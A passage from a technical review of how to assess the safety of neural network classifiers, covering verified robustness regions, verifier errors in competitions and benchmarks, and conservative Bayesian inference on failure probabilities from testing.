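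These calculations normally require an exact probability distribution for the inputs, which an assessor rarely has. *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) proposes a method that starts instead from ranges for the probabilities and for how the inputs depend on each other. It carries these ranges through each layer to give guaranteed lower and upper limits on the probability that the output is safe. This would suit an operational profile that developers know only roughly, but the method has no software implementation yet.

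An older objection is that averages over inputs may be unsuitable for safety-critical systems. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, point out that counterexamples often occupy a negligible part of the input space, so a probability can hide them. But a failure probability should give almost no weight to errors on inputs that almost never occur. The objection is stronger if an attacker can choose the inputs, since counterexamples then become common in use.

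Cardelli and colleagues estimate the probability that a Bayesian neural network is robust around one input. Such a network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values, so they repeatedly draw a set of weights and use a verifier to check whether the resulting network is robust around that input. By the simplest of their formulas, 738 such checks are enough to estimate the probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. This probability describes the variation between possible networks around one input, not the chance that one deployed network fails on its next input.

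Quantitative proofs do not solve the distance problem either. They allow some errors inside a region, but a new image still has to fall inside the region for the proof to cover it. The MNIST count was zero even though it assumed that every region of radius 0.2 was valid.

### A measurement that would settle the question

The MNIST counts come closest to measuring the share of inputs that fall outside every verified region, but MNIST is a benchmark of handwritten digits, not data from a product in use. A convincing study would choose a realistic task and fix the network and its verified regions before collecting new inputs at random from operation. It would report how many of those inputs fall outside every region, with an upper confidence limit on the share.

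The study should also label some of the covered inputs to check the regions, especially if it uses activation patterns, because their coverage can be high even when there are many errors.

If the uncovered share were close to 1, the proofs would barely lower the bound or reduce the labelling needed for a direct test. A share below 0.01 would make the direct argument worth using, at least for modest requirements, and could cut the labelling for a direct test by about 99% if the regions were valid. The most promising candidates for such a low share are networks with few sensor inputs and networks that process images from fixed cameras, where the scene is nearly the same every time.

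## How much doubt attaches to labels and verification tools?

Even if the verified regions contained nearly all the inputs encountered in use, θ would still have to allow for doubts about the labels, the verifier and the operational profile. Zhao and colleagues left the choice of θ open, but readers can now draw on measurements of image datasets and the verifiers' track records.

### Distances between images with different labels

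In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how close images with different labels come to each other in four datasets. These include SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet. Distance is again the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Usual radius | Closest training pair | Closest test and training image | Training pair ÷ radius |
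|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 7 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 3 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 36 |

A region of the usual radius around a training image therefore contains no differently labeled image from the same dataset, apart from a few images that the researchers left out.

Yang and colleagues call data r-separated if any two inputs with different labels are at least 2r apart. They prove that a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is then both correct and robust within r of every input in the data. For example, an input within r of a red signal is at least 2r − r = r from every green one, so red is at least as close. The networks they trained fell well short of this. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network labelled 93.8% of test images correctly, but 0% when an attacker could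 change each pixel by up to 0.031. Their most robust network labelled 84.7% correctly without the attack and 52.3% with it.

The images left out of the table matter when the required failure probability is very low. SVHN has one image that appears twice with different labels, which would make the separation zero, and one very noisy image. These are three examples out of 73,257, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵. This fraction is negligible in a benchmark, but if such images were equally common in use, they could account for 40% of an allowed failure probability of 10⁻⁴.

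A minimum over a finite sample also tends to overstate the true separation, because adding examples can lower the minimum but never raise it. In the first railway example, the closest red and green readings are 0.475 and 0.525, so the measured separation is 0.05, but the true separation is zero because red and green meet at 0.5. With 1,000 random readings the measured separation would be about 0.002, and with a million it would be about 0.000002. For images, which can vary in many more ways, the minimum would shrink much more slowly, so even a large dataset could show a wide gap where none exists. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that images from different classes may be close together but too rare to appear in a test set.

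An assessor needs to know how often the next input falls in a region whose centre has a different true label, not the minimum distance between all possible images. None of the 10,000 MNIST test images fell in such a region at a radius of 0.1. If they were a random sample of the inputs met in use, the assessor could be 95% confident that this happens for at most 0.03% of inputs, and could add 0.0003 to ε to allow for it. Lowering that allowance to 10⁻⁵ would require about 300,000 labelled images.

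This evidence is weaker than it looks because the regions are nearly empty. Geng and colleagues found that regions of radius 0.2 contained no MNIST test images, so none fell in a region with the right label. The measurements give no direct evidence about the labels of inputs that do fall inside a region.

Coverage is easier to achieve for networks with few inputs, but some datasets with few features are poorly separated. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examined 13 datasets, and in five of them some examples had very similar features but different labels. Separating the classes in these five required removing between 3% and 32% of the examples. Verified regions might cover most of a hospital tool's patients, but two nearly identical patients could still have different outcomes.

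Separation also doesn't make distance a good guide to the label in general. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can still be closer to an image from another class than to images from its own. Developers who enlarge the regions to gain coverage therefore need new evidence about the labels.

### When robustness guarantees an error

If a verifier proves that a network answers "red" throughout a region that contains a signal that is really green, the network must be wrong about that signal. A more robust network makes such mistakes over a larger area. Researchers call this an invariance error, because the network fails to respond to a change that alters the correct answer.

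Jacobsen and colleagues showed in 2019 that they could alter the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing a network's internal activations. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) made changes to images that were small enough for some networks to be provably robust to them, but that altered the class according to human judges. They also found that training against ordinary adversarial examples makes networks worse at handling such images.

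These findings are compatible with the distances Yang and colleagues measured. The two closest MNIST training images with different labels are 0.737 apart, so an image halfway between them is less than 0.37 from each. If both had regions of radius 0.4, the halfway image would lie in both. A network can give it only one label, so at least one region must be invalid. At a radius of 0.1, no two training images with different labels have overlapping regions.

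Another difference is that Yang and colleagues measured collected images, while Tramèr and colleagues constructed theirs. Constructed images contribute to the failure probability only in proportion to how often similar images occur in use. On a railway, snow might produce a similar image by hiding part of a signal, but an arbitrary pattern of pixel changes would not occur.

An assessor could test a chosen radius by moving the image at the centre of each sampled region towards the nearest image of another class, stopping at the region's edge, and asking people to label the result. If the label stayed the same in 300 randomly chosen regions, the assessor could be 95% confident that it changes at the tested edge point in at most about 1% of regions. The true label could still change elsewhere in a region, so the test is better at showing that a radius is too large than at proving that it is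 small enough.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

The annual verification competition produces the largest public record of verifiers' mistakes. Ladner and colleagues report that eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result in the main part of the 2026 competition. The table shows six of the 13 tools.

| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|
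| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The last column counts missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, so dividing it by the number of answers does not give the rate of false proofs. Counterexample errors would not make a verified region invalid. Agate, an early prototype, received no credit for any counterexample, so most of its 955 incorrect results were probably counterexample errors.

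The count can also miss false proofs. For most tasks nobody knows the right answer, so the organisers accept a proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so a tool gains on average by answering whenever the chance that its answer will be marked incorrect is below 10/160, or 6.25%. This rule is reasonable for a competition, but a safety assessor would want a much lower chance of error.

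*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from 2023 in which a verifier called Marabou reported proofs for every task in a set based on vision transformers, a type of image network. No tool found a counterexample, so the result looked like a complete success. It later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

Results on the transformer tasks in the 2026 competition were similar. A tool called ACT proved all 200, the overall winner α,β-CROWN proved 123, and again no tool found a counterexample. ACT may simply be better at these networks, but we can't confirm that from the competition results.

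An unusually good result can be a reason to doubt a verification tool more. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 2% chance that a tool has a fault that makes it report every task as proved, and a 5% chance that a sound tool would prove all 200 tasks. After a perfect score, the assessor's probability that the tool has this fault should rise to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05), or about 29%.

### Tests with planted counterexamples

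Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark for which they know some of the answers. Verifiers usually begin with a quick attack that searches for counterexamples, so an obvious one would never test the proof itself. The researchers therefore hide theirs in four steps:

1. For half of the examples, choose a random altered version within the permitted distance and assign it a wrong label.
2. Train a network to give that wrong label by a small margin, so that the error does not stand out.
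3. At the same time, train the network to resist attacks everywhere else, using the altered inputs from several recent rounds of training.
4. Discard any planted counterexample that fails to fool the network or that a stronger attack can find.

The other half of the examples have no planted counterexample, so developers cannot assume that every property is false. The benchmark has 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples. It exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

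The 2026 competition included 60 tasks from a version of this benchmark. NeuralSAT gave eight incorrect results and α,β-CROWN gave one, while Vibecheck and PyRAT gave none. Another set had 100 networks built from logic puzzles, half of them with a known counterexample. Four tools answered all 100 correctly, but another, SuperSimple, gave 14 incorrect results.

Suppose a verifier gives no false proof for any of the 206 planted counterexamples. If these were independent and typical of the assessor's own tasks, the assessor could say with 95% confidence that the tool has at most a 1.4% chance of proving a false property. But one bug can affect every task on the same network, so the counterexamples may not be independent. Counting the 26 networks instead of the 206 counterexamples raises the limit to about 11%.

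The share of proofs that are false also depends on how many false properties the tool is given. In the CIFAR-10 test described earlier, α,β-CROWN proved 6,604 properties and found counterexamples to about 1,092 others where the network's label was correct. If it had wrongly proved 1.4% of the false properties, about 16 of its proofs, or 0.24%, would be wrong. If it had wrongly proved 11%, about 133 of its proofs, or 2%, would be wrong.

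These are upper limits, and the real rates may be far lower. To show with such tests that fewer than one proof in 10,000 is false, an assessor would need about 5,000 planted counterexamples, each in an independent network, and the verifier would have to make no mistakes on them. No benchmark comes close to that. The evidence so far is good enough to rank verifiers and find bugs, but not to support claims of very low error rates.

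Developers can also look for bugs while a tool is running. ACT, for example, computes ranges that should contain all of the network's internal values, then runs the network on sample inputs and checks whether the actual values fall inside. A value outside its range proves that something is wrong, but the ranges can still be wrong when the check finds none. Running a second verifier also helps, provided the two tools don't depend on the same solver or library.

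### Rounding and the deployed network

Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers. Suppose a network calculates the score for "red" minus the score for "green" as 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000. The exact answer is 1. In the common 32-bit format, numbers of this size are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect and the computer gets 0. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives the correct answer. Real networks rarely use such extreme numbers, but small rounding errors can change a label when two scores are almost equal.

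*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes counterexamples that worked on one machine but not on another. When the organisers required an exact violation on their own machine, they counted 62 incorrect results. When they allowed a tolerance of one millionth, the count rose to 495. The additional 433 were all proofs that had counted as correct when an exact violation was required, and 382 came from one tool, SobolBox.

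Some of these proofs may have been correct. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance can change the property being checked, so one tool may prove the original property while another finds a counterexample only to the relaxed version. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the region. If the network's output misses the required violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool keeps its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof. The organisers note that the reference calculation is also rounded, so the closest cases still have no machine-independent answer.

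Developers can avoid most of this doubt by proving a larger lead than they need. If they show that rounding can change the lead by at most 0.001, a proof that "red" always leads by more than 0.001 guarantees that it still leads in the rounded network. Some regions won't meet this stricter requirement, so ε rises a little.

Larger differences between the verified network and the deployed one need a new proof. Engineers often convert a network to 8-bit numbers to make it run faster on a small device, and a proof about the original may not apply to the converted version.

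### Proofs that another program can check

Some verifiers supply a certificate with each proof, which a much simpler program can check.

The earlier example of branch and bound shows how this works. The input x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the current label leads by 0.15 − max(0, x − 0.5) − max(0, 0.5 − x). The certificate splits the region at 0.5 and gives a contradiction for each half:

| Case | Lead | A change of label would need | But the region has |
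|---|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 0.5 | 0.65 − x | x ≥ 0.65 | x ≤ 0.6 |
| x ≤ 0.5 | x − 0.35 | x ≤ 0.35 | x ≥ 0.4 |

The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover the region and that each pair of inequalities is impossible. A large network can require very many cases, each with a contradiction that combines thousands of inequalities, but the checker doesn't have to find the cases or the contradictions. Bugs in the verifier that produced the certificate don't matter, because a faulty certificate will fail the check.

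Ladner and colleagues describe requiring certificates as a long-term goal for the competition. Zhou and colleagues note that the proof-producing method by Isac and colleagues works with only one particular verifier. An assessor who uses unchecked proofs must therefore rely on the tool's track record.

Even when a proof has been checked, there could still be errors in the checker, in the translation of the network into inequalities, or from rounding. The checker can be small enough for a person to review or to verify formally, as Tobler and colleagues did for their robustness certifier. A 2% doubt about the tool is much easier to defend for a checked proof than for thousands of unchecked ones, where even an error rate of 0.24% would make at least one false proof almost certain.

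### Adding up the doubts

Suppose the assessor's doubt is at most 5% about the labels, 2% about the tool and 3% about the operational profile. These add up to at most 10%, so θ is at least 0.90 even if the doubts are dependent.

This rule, known as the union bound, is exact only when no two of the problems can occur together.

| Relationship between the doubts | Calculation | θ |
|---|---|---|
| No two problems occur together | 1 − (0.05 + 0.02 + 0.03) | 0.900 |
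| Independent | 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97 | 0.903 |
| The smaller problems occur only with the largest | 1 − 0.05 | 0.950 |

Assuming independence would raise θ by only 0.003, so there is little reason to assume it. Using the last row requires strong evidence that the problems have a common cause.

Each doubt must refer to a precise claim. The 5% doubt about labels could refer to the claim that at most 0.03% of inputs fall in a region with the wrong label. The number of MNIST test images would give 95% classical confidence in that claim, and the assessor would add 0.0003 to ε. The claim that no region contains a second true label would warrant far more than 5% doubt.

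An assessor who is unsure how large a doubt is can use its average over the possible values. If the assessor thinks the doubt about the tool is equally likely to be 2% or 10%, the average is 6%, and θ falls to 0.86. An optimistic best guess would understate the doubt when it could be much larger.

### A second line of argument

If a doubt is too large, the assessor can look for separate evidence for the same bound. Littlewood and Wright studied these two-legged arguments in 2007, using a simplified safety system with one leg of evidence from testing and the other from verification. In one plausible example, adding the second leg reduced the doubt to a third. They also found cases in which a second leg that fully supported the claim made the assessor less confident overall.

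How much a second argument helps depends on which assumptions it shares with the first. Suppose robustness proofs and a direct test both support the same bound, each with a total doubt of 10%. If they share only the 3% doubt about the operational profile, and the other 7% in each is independent, the chance that both arguments fail is at most 0.03 + 0.07 × 0.07, or about 3.5%. The drop from 10% to 3.5% is close to the reduction in Littlewood and Wright's example.

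But if the same people labelled the centres and the test inputs, both arguments are also subject to the same 5% doubt about the labels. The chance that both fail could then be as high as 0.08 + 0.02 × 0.02, or about 8%. The second argument removes most of the doubt about the tool but very little of the other doubt, so new labels from different people would help more than a second verifier.

### Asking experts for the numbers

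No dataset gives the chance that a tool has an undiscovered bug or that next year's signals will look like this year's. Zhao and colleagues refer assessors to the methods in O'Hagan and colleagues' 2006 book on eliciting expert judgement. Typically, several experts give their estimates separately, explain their reasons to each other and then revise. In some methods, the experts are also tested on questions with known answers, and the estimates of those who do well get more weight.

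It might be useful to ask experts how many of 100 teams using the verifier on networks like this one would end up with at least one false proof that matters. Tests with planted counterexamples could then give the experts feedback on their answers.

However, a figure as low as 2% is hard to check. Suppose an expert assigns a 2% doubt to each of 50 tools, and one turns out to be faulty, as the expert predicted. If the right figure were 5%, there would still be a 28% chance of finding at most one faulty tool. The 2026 competition had only 13 tools, too few to tell whether an expert's 2% should have been 5%.

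Another approach is to make experts explain why each piece of evidence deserves confidence. Burton and colleagues proposed a framework for this in 2019 and applied it to a network that recognises pedestrians. The framework examines how much the evidence about the network's performance contributes to the safety case. Zhao and colleagues cite this work for a fuller list of the assumptions behind their bound. Explaining the evidence can reveal a missing assumption, which is a more serious error than a slightly wrong estimate because it amounts to assigning that assumption zero doubt. But someone still has to translate the reasons into a value for θ.

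### Objections to numerical confidence

Some safety researchers think assessors should not attempt this translation yet, if at all. In 2017, Graydon and Holloway reviewed proposed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. They found that supporters usually offered one example with a plausible result and little evidence that the methods worked in practice. They also constructed cases in which the methods gave implausible results, and concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone relied on them to approve a critical system.

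This criticism is strongest against methods with invented rules for combining confidence. The union bound is a theorem of probability, so correct inputs always give a valid bound. But if the 5%, 2% and 3% are guesses, so is the result, and a figure such as θ = 0.90 can make it look like a measurement.

Zhao and colleagues think every safety case faces this difficulty, including those in which people rank their confidence as low, medium or high, or leave it unstated. They acknowledge that assigning probabilities to conventional software is controversial, but think probabilities suit neural networks, whose behaviour is uncertain in ways that engineers naturally describe with probability.

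Bloomfield and Rushby take a middle position, treating probability as one way to assess confidence, alongside checking that the argument is logically sound, looking for objections to it, and examining the risks that remain. On this view, a high θ cannot compensate for a gap in the reasoning. If nobody has checked the labels of the centres, the assessor should check them rather than reduce θ from 0.90 to 0.85.

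Conservative Bayesian inference doesn't need a precise value for θ. An assessor who can defend only a range, such as 0.80 to 0.95, can use 0.80, which is normally the cautious choice. If the system is acceptable at that value, disagreement over the rest of the range doesn't matter. If it is acceptable only at 0.99, the combined doubt about the labels, the tool and the operational profile must not exceed 1%. The tool might account for little of that 1% if its proofs are checked. The labels and the profile are larger obstacles, since no proof checker exists for them.

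## What a partial prior adds once test results are in

Suppose an assessor can defend the statement Pr(pfd ≤ 10⁻⁴) = 0.9, and the network then passes a few thousand operational tests. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, uses these tests to update every complete prior that fits the statement and reports the least favourable result.

### Finding the worst prior

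A partial prior divides the possible failure probabilities into intervals and gives each a total belief, such as 0.9 for the interval from 0 to 10⁻⁴ and 0.1 for the rest. In their 2025 paper, Salako and Muhammad prove that for any full prior matching these totals, there is another that gives the same answer and puts all the belief in each interval at a single point. The search over priors therefore has to cover only the positions of a few points.

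The resulting priors look artificial because they rule out almost every possible failure probability. Salako and Muhammad (2026) reply that nobody needs to hold these priors. An assessor could have held them without contradicting the evidence, so the doubts they lead to are justified until someone finds evidence against those priors.

The worst prior also depends on the question and on the test results. Bishop and colleagues warn that an assessor who has found the highest possible mean failure probability, m, cannot use (1 − m)ᵀ as a conservative estimate of the chance of surviving T demands, because that question has a different worst prior.

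### One bound and no failures

Suppose the partial prior is Pr(pfd ≤ ε) = θ, the network passes n independent tests, and the application requires a failure probability of at most b. A network with failure probability x passes all the tests with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. Bayes' theorem gives

Pr(pfd ≤ b, given n passes) = G / (G + H)

G is the average of (1 − x)ⁿ over the prior, counting only values of x up to b, and H is the same average for values above b. The worst prior makes G as small and H as large as the partial statement allows. If b is greater than ε, it does so in three steps:

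1. The belief θ lies between 0 and ε, so it counts towards G. Since (1 − x)ⁿ falls as x rises, this belief contributes least if all of it is at ε, where it adds θ(1 − ε)ⁿ.
2. The other 1 − θ lies above ε. Any of it between ε and b would also count towards G, so the worst prior has none there.
3. Above b, the belief adds most to H if it is as close to b as possible, where it adds (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ.

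The lowest confidence is therefore

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general version that allows for failures. With θ = 0.9, ε = 10⁻⁴, b = 10⁻³ and 1,000 failure-free tests, the two terms are 0.9 × 0.905 = 0.814 and 0.1 × 0.368 = 0.037. Confidence that the failure probability is at most b therefore rises from 90% to 0.814 / (0.814 + 0.037) = 95.7%.

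Solving for n gives the number of tests needed for a chosen confidence c:

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / ln[(1 − ε) / (1 − b)]

The table shows the results for 99% confidence in a failure probability of at most 10⁻³.

| Bound in the prior, ε | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.9 | θ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fault-free) | 4,593 | 2,397 | 1,650 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 5,103 | 2,663 | 1,834 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 9,184 | 4,793 | 3,299 |
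| 10⁻³ | never | never | never |

The classical 99% limit, which is not a degree of belief, takes 4,603 tests. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the partial prior takes fewer tests only if θ is above about 0.61.

Once ε is a tenth of the requirement, lowering it further helps little. Lowering ε from 10⁻⁴ to zero saves 266 tests at θ = 0.9, while raising θ from 0.9 to 0.95 saves 829. Developers in this position would gain more from checking labels and proofs than from verifying more regions.

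Zhao, Robu and colleagues consider how many miles a self-driving car must drive without a fatality before an assessor can be 95% confident that its rate of fatal accidents is no higher than that of human drivers. The classical method requires 275 million miles. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, and one who starts out 10% confident of this needs 476 million.

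### When the prior bound is too loose

If b equals ε, the worst prior has θ at ε and 1 − θ just above it. The network is practically as likely to pass the tests in either case, so confidence in b stays at θ however many it passes. (The formula that Zhao, Robu and colleagues print gives zero here, but their proof covers this case and gives θ.)

If b is below ε, all of the belief θ could lie between b and ε. Nothing would then count towards G, so confidence in b would be zero for every n.

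Verified regions therefore help in this calculation only if the uncovered share is smaller than the required failure probability, and preferably much smaller. The 20 regions in the railway example gave ε = 0.04. If the requirement were 0.05 and θ were 0.9, reaching 99% confidence would take 229 failure-free tests, against 90 for the classical limit. If the requirement were 10⁻⁴, this prior alone could never give any confidence that it was met.

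The loose bound may not reduce the number of tests needed, even when combined with another belief. Suppose separate evidence supports 10% confidence that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁵. With this belief alone, 99% confidence in a bound of 10⁻⁴ takes about 75,500 tests. The verified regions add at least 90% confidence in a bound of 0.04, but the number of tests stays the same because the worst prior consistent with both beliefs still places 90% of its probability just above 10⁻⁴, which is below 0.04.

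Replacing "at least 90%" with "exactly 90%" would not be conservative here. It would put a tenth of the belief above 0.04, where a few hundred tests would practically eliminate it, and would make it appear that about 1,300 fewer tests are needed.

### The mean failure probability

Bishop and colleagues originally asked how high the mean failure probability could be. If we are 90% confident that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴, the mean before testing can be as high as about 0.1, because in the worst case the remaining 10% belongs to a network that always fails. Such a network would fail its first test, so the limit soon drops as the network passes tests.

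| Failure-free tests | Highest possible mean |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10009 |
| 100 | 0.00049 |
| 1,000 | 0.00014 |

With a uniform prior, reaching a mean of 0.00014 would take about 7,200 tests. So the partial prior is much more useful for the mean than it first appears, as long as some tests follow.

The limit can approach 10⁻⁴ but never go below it, because in the worst prior all of the 90% probability lies at exactly 10⁻⁴. Bishop and colleagues think a real expert would find this too conservative after a very long record of success. One remedy is to state a second, lower bound with its own confidence, but people are poor at judging such small probabilities. Another is to assign some probability to the system having no faults, so that the limit can fall towards zero.

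### What one failure does

For a network with failure probability x, the probability of the test results is (1 − x)ⁿ if all n tests pass, but x(1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹ if one fails, which is zero when x is zero. The statement Pr(pfd ≤ 10⁻⁴) = 0.9 allows all of the 90% to be at zero, so a single failure eliminates that 90%. Confidence in every bound below 1 then falls to zero, and later successes cannot restore it.

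This seems absurd, since one failure in a million tests is good evidence of a low failure probability. It arises because the assessor has not said how much of the 90% confidence covers networks that fail occasionally. If all of it depends on the network being fault-free, a single failure removes the whole basis for confidence.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues avoid this with a second statement, that the failure probability is certainly at least some small number l. The belief θ then lies between l and ε. Unless the test run is very long, its worst position after one failure is at l, and the lowest confidence in b becomes

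θl(1 − l)ⁿ⁻¹ / [θl(1 − l)ⁿ⁻¹ + (1 − θ)b(1 − b)ⁿ⁻¹]

The formula also assumes that n is at least 1/b. The table shows the total number of tests, including the failed one, needed for 99% confidence when θ = 0.9, ε = 10⁻⁴ and b = 10⁻³.

| Lowest possible failure probability, l | Tests with one failure |
|---|---|
| 0 | no number is enough |
| 10⁻⁷ | 11,605 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 9,312 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 7,072 |

Without a failure, 2,663 tests were enough. With one failure, the classical limit requires 6,636 tests, so the partial prior no longer saves any testing, even with a floor of 10⁻⁵. At that floor, a second failure would raise the total to 11,722 tests, and each further failure would add about 4,650.

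Even after many failures, CBI can require far more test miles than other methods. In an example with 43 fatal accidents, Zhao, Robu and colleagues find that CBI requires 79 billion miles, compared with 6.4 billion for a uniform prior.

### Where a floor could come from

The Bayes error is one possible source of a lower bound on the failure probability, since no classifier can do better. Salako and Muhammad (2026) suggest using estimates of it, along with the errors that remain in the best comparable systems. They cite a comparison of pedestrian detectors on six datasets in which all 16 detectors still made errors.

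A floor of this kind is plausible for a network that reads ambiguous images. But if every input has one fixed true label, the Bayes error is zero and cannot provide a floor. The calculation also requires certainty, which an estimate from a few disputed labels does not provide.

After a failure, a higher floor makes the result more favourable. In the table, raising it from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ reduces the number of tests needed by more than 4,500. An assessor who sets the floor too high to seem cautious about the network therefore gets an optimistic answer. Salako and Muhammad advise lowering the floor, if necessary to zero, when the evidence doesn't rule out smaller values.

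The assessor can divide the prior into three intervals instead of treating a floor on the failure probability as certain. For example, the prior could assign a probability of 0.1 to values up to 10⁻⁵, 0.8 to values between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, and 0.1 to higher values. A failure could eliminate the first 0.1, because all of it could be at zero, but the 0.8 would remain. Reaching 99% confidence would then take 7,191 tests, only 119 more than if the assessor were certain of a 10⁻⁵ floor.

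Robustness proofs can put an upper bound on how often a network fails, but they give no reason to think that it fails at least once in 100,000 inputs. The assessor needs other evidence for that, such as disputed labels or the record of similar networks.

If the assessor records the type of each failure, confidence can still fall to zero despite a lower bound on the total failure probability. Suppose the assessor is certain that this total is at least 10⁻⁵, and the network reads one red signal as green. Under the worst prior, the whole 10⁻⁵ can come from the opposite error, reading green as red. The observed error is then impossible for every network in the favourable part of the prior, so confidence falls to zero. Salako and Muhammad show that a separate lower bound for each type of error prevents this. Without these bounds, the assessor could get confidence above zero only by ignoring which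 error occurred, which is hard to justify when one type is much more dangerous than the other.

### Fault-freeness and future survival

Strigini and Povyakalo combine test results with confidence in fault-freeness. They consider an assessor who gives fault-freeness a probability P, has seen s failure-free demands, and wants to know the chance of surviving t more. In the worst case, all the remaining belief is at a single failure probability q, so the chance is

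[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ˢ⁺ᵗ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ˢ]

The worst value of q lies somewhere between 0 and 1, because a network with q close to 1 would already have failed, and one with q close to 0 will probably keep working. The table gives the lowest chance of survival when s is large.

| Future demands, compared with past | P = 0.5 | P = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth as many | 0.974 | 0.996 |
| Equally many | 0.828 | 0.974 |
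| Ten times as many | 0.596 | 0.927 |
| No limit | 0.5 | 0.9 |

By comparison, with 90% confidence in 10⁻⁴ and 10,000 failure-free demands, the guaranteed chance of surviving another 10,000 is only 0.36.

A single failure destroys this assurance, but Strigini and Povyakalo consider that an advantage, because owners normally withdraw a supposedly fault-free product once it fails. Their argument is reasonable for a simple shutdown system. Users of a neural network that processes camera images usually expect some errors from the start, so they need a prior that remains useful after errors occur.

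### The comparison with a uniform prior

Salako and Muhammad (2025) compare how much testing CBI and a uniform prior require to show a 99.01% chance of handling the next 46 demands without failure. If no demands fail in testing, the uniform prior requires 4,602 demands and CBI requires 46,861. If one fails, the totals are 9,229 and 52,320.

This tenfold difference doesn't mean that partial priors generally require more testing. The researchers derived their partial prior from the uniform one, by keeping only its probabilities for three intervals:

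| Failure probability | Prior belief |
|---|---|
| up to 10⁻⁶ | 0.000001 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ | 0.000099 |
| above 10⁻⁴ | 0.9999 |

The prior places very little belief in low failure probabilities. An assessor who was 90% confident that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴ would need only about 320 failure-free demands to reach the same goal in the worst case.

The comparison shows how much the uniform prior's detailed shape contributes. The prior gives a specific probability to every range of failure probability above 10⁻⁴, and the tests quickly rule out most of those ranges. An assessor who chose a uniform prior only because it seemed neutral would have no evidence for that shape, but would still rely on it to avoid about 42,000 tests.

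### Correlated tests

All of these calculations assume independent tests. Salako and Zhao relax this assumption with a model that has two unknowns, the failure probability x and the probability λ that a test fails if the previous one failed. The tests are independent if λ equals x, while failures and successes tend to come in runs if λ is greater than x.

In the extreme case, λ = 1, every test gives the same result as the one before. A network then passes n tests with probability 1 − x for any n, so only the first test provides information. Something similar could happen in practice if all the tests were unusually easy or the checking program missed failures.

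Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, combine this model with the partial prior Pr(pfd ≤ ε) = θ. Suppose the assessor also gives a probability of φ to positive correlation. The worst prior assigns φ to a network with a failure probability just above b and λ = 1. If φ is no more than 1 − θ, the lowest confidence in b is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + φ(1 − b) + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

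As n grows, every term that contains n shrinks towards zero, but φ(1 − b) does not. The table shows the effect of a 1% doubt about independence, with b = 10⁻³ and θ = 0.9.

| Failure-free tests | ε = 10⁻⁴, no doubt | ε = 10⁻⁴, 1% doubt | Fault-free (ε = 0), 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 95.0% | 95.4% |
| 2,663 | 99.0% | 97.7% | 98.2% |
| 4,400 | 99.8% | 98.1% | 98.8% |
| 20,000 | almost 100% | 92.4% | 98.9% |
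| 50,000 | almost 100% | 37.8% | 98.9% |

With ε = 10⁻⁴, confidence never reaches 99%. It peaks after about 4,400 tests and then falls, because a network with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ would probably have failed at least once in 50,000 independent tests, so a perfect record becomes better evidence that something is wrong with the tests. Salako and Zhao found the same rise and fall in their earlier paper, even with a complete prior for the failure probability.

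In one example, the network passes 100,000 tests and ε is 10⁻⁵. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, they can be 99% confident that the failure probability is at most 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. If the assessor has a 0.35% doubt about independence, the 99% bound is 0.1, about 2,000 times higher.

A prior probability that the network is fault-free remains more useful after testing, because a fault-free network would pass any number of tests. As the network passes more tests, confidence rises towards θ / [θ + φ(1 − b)], which is 98.9% in the example.

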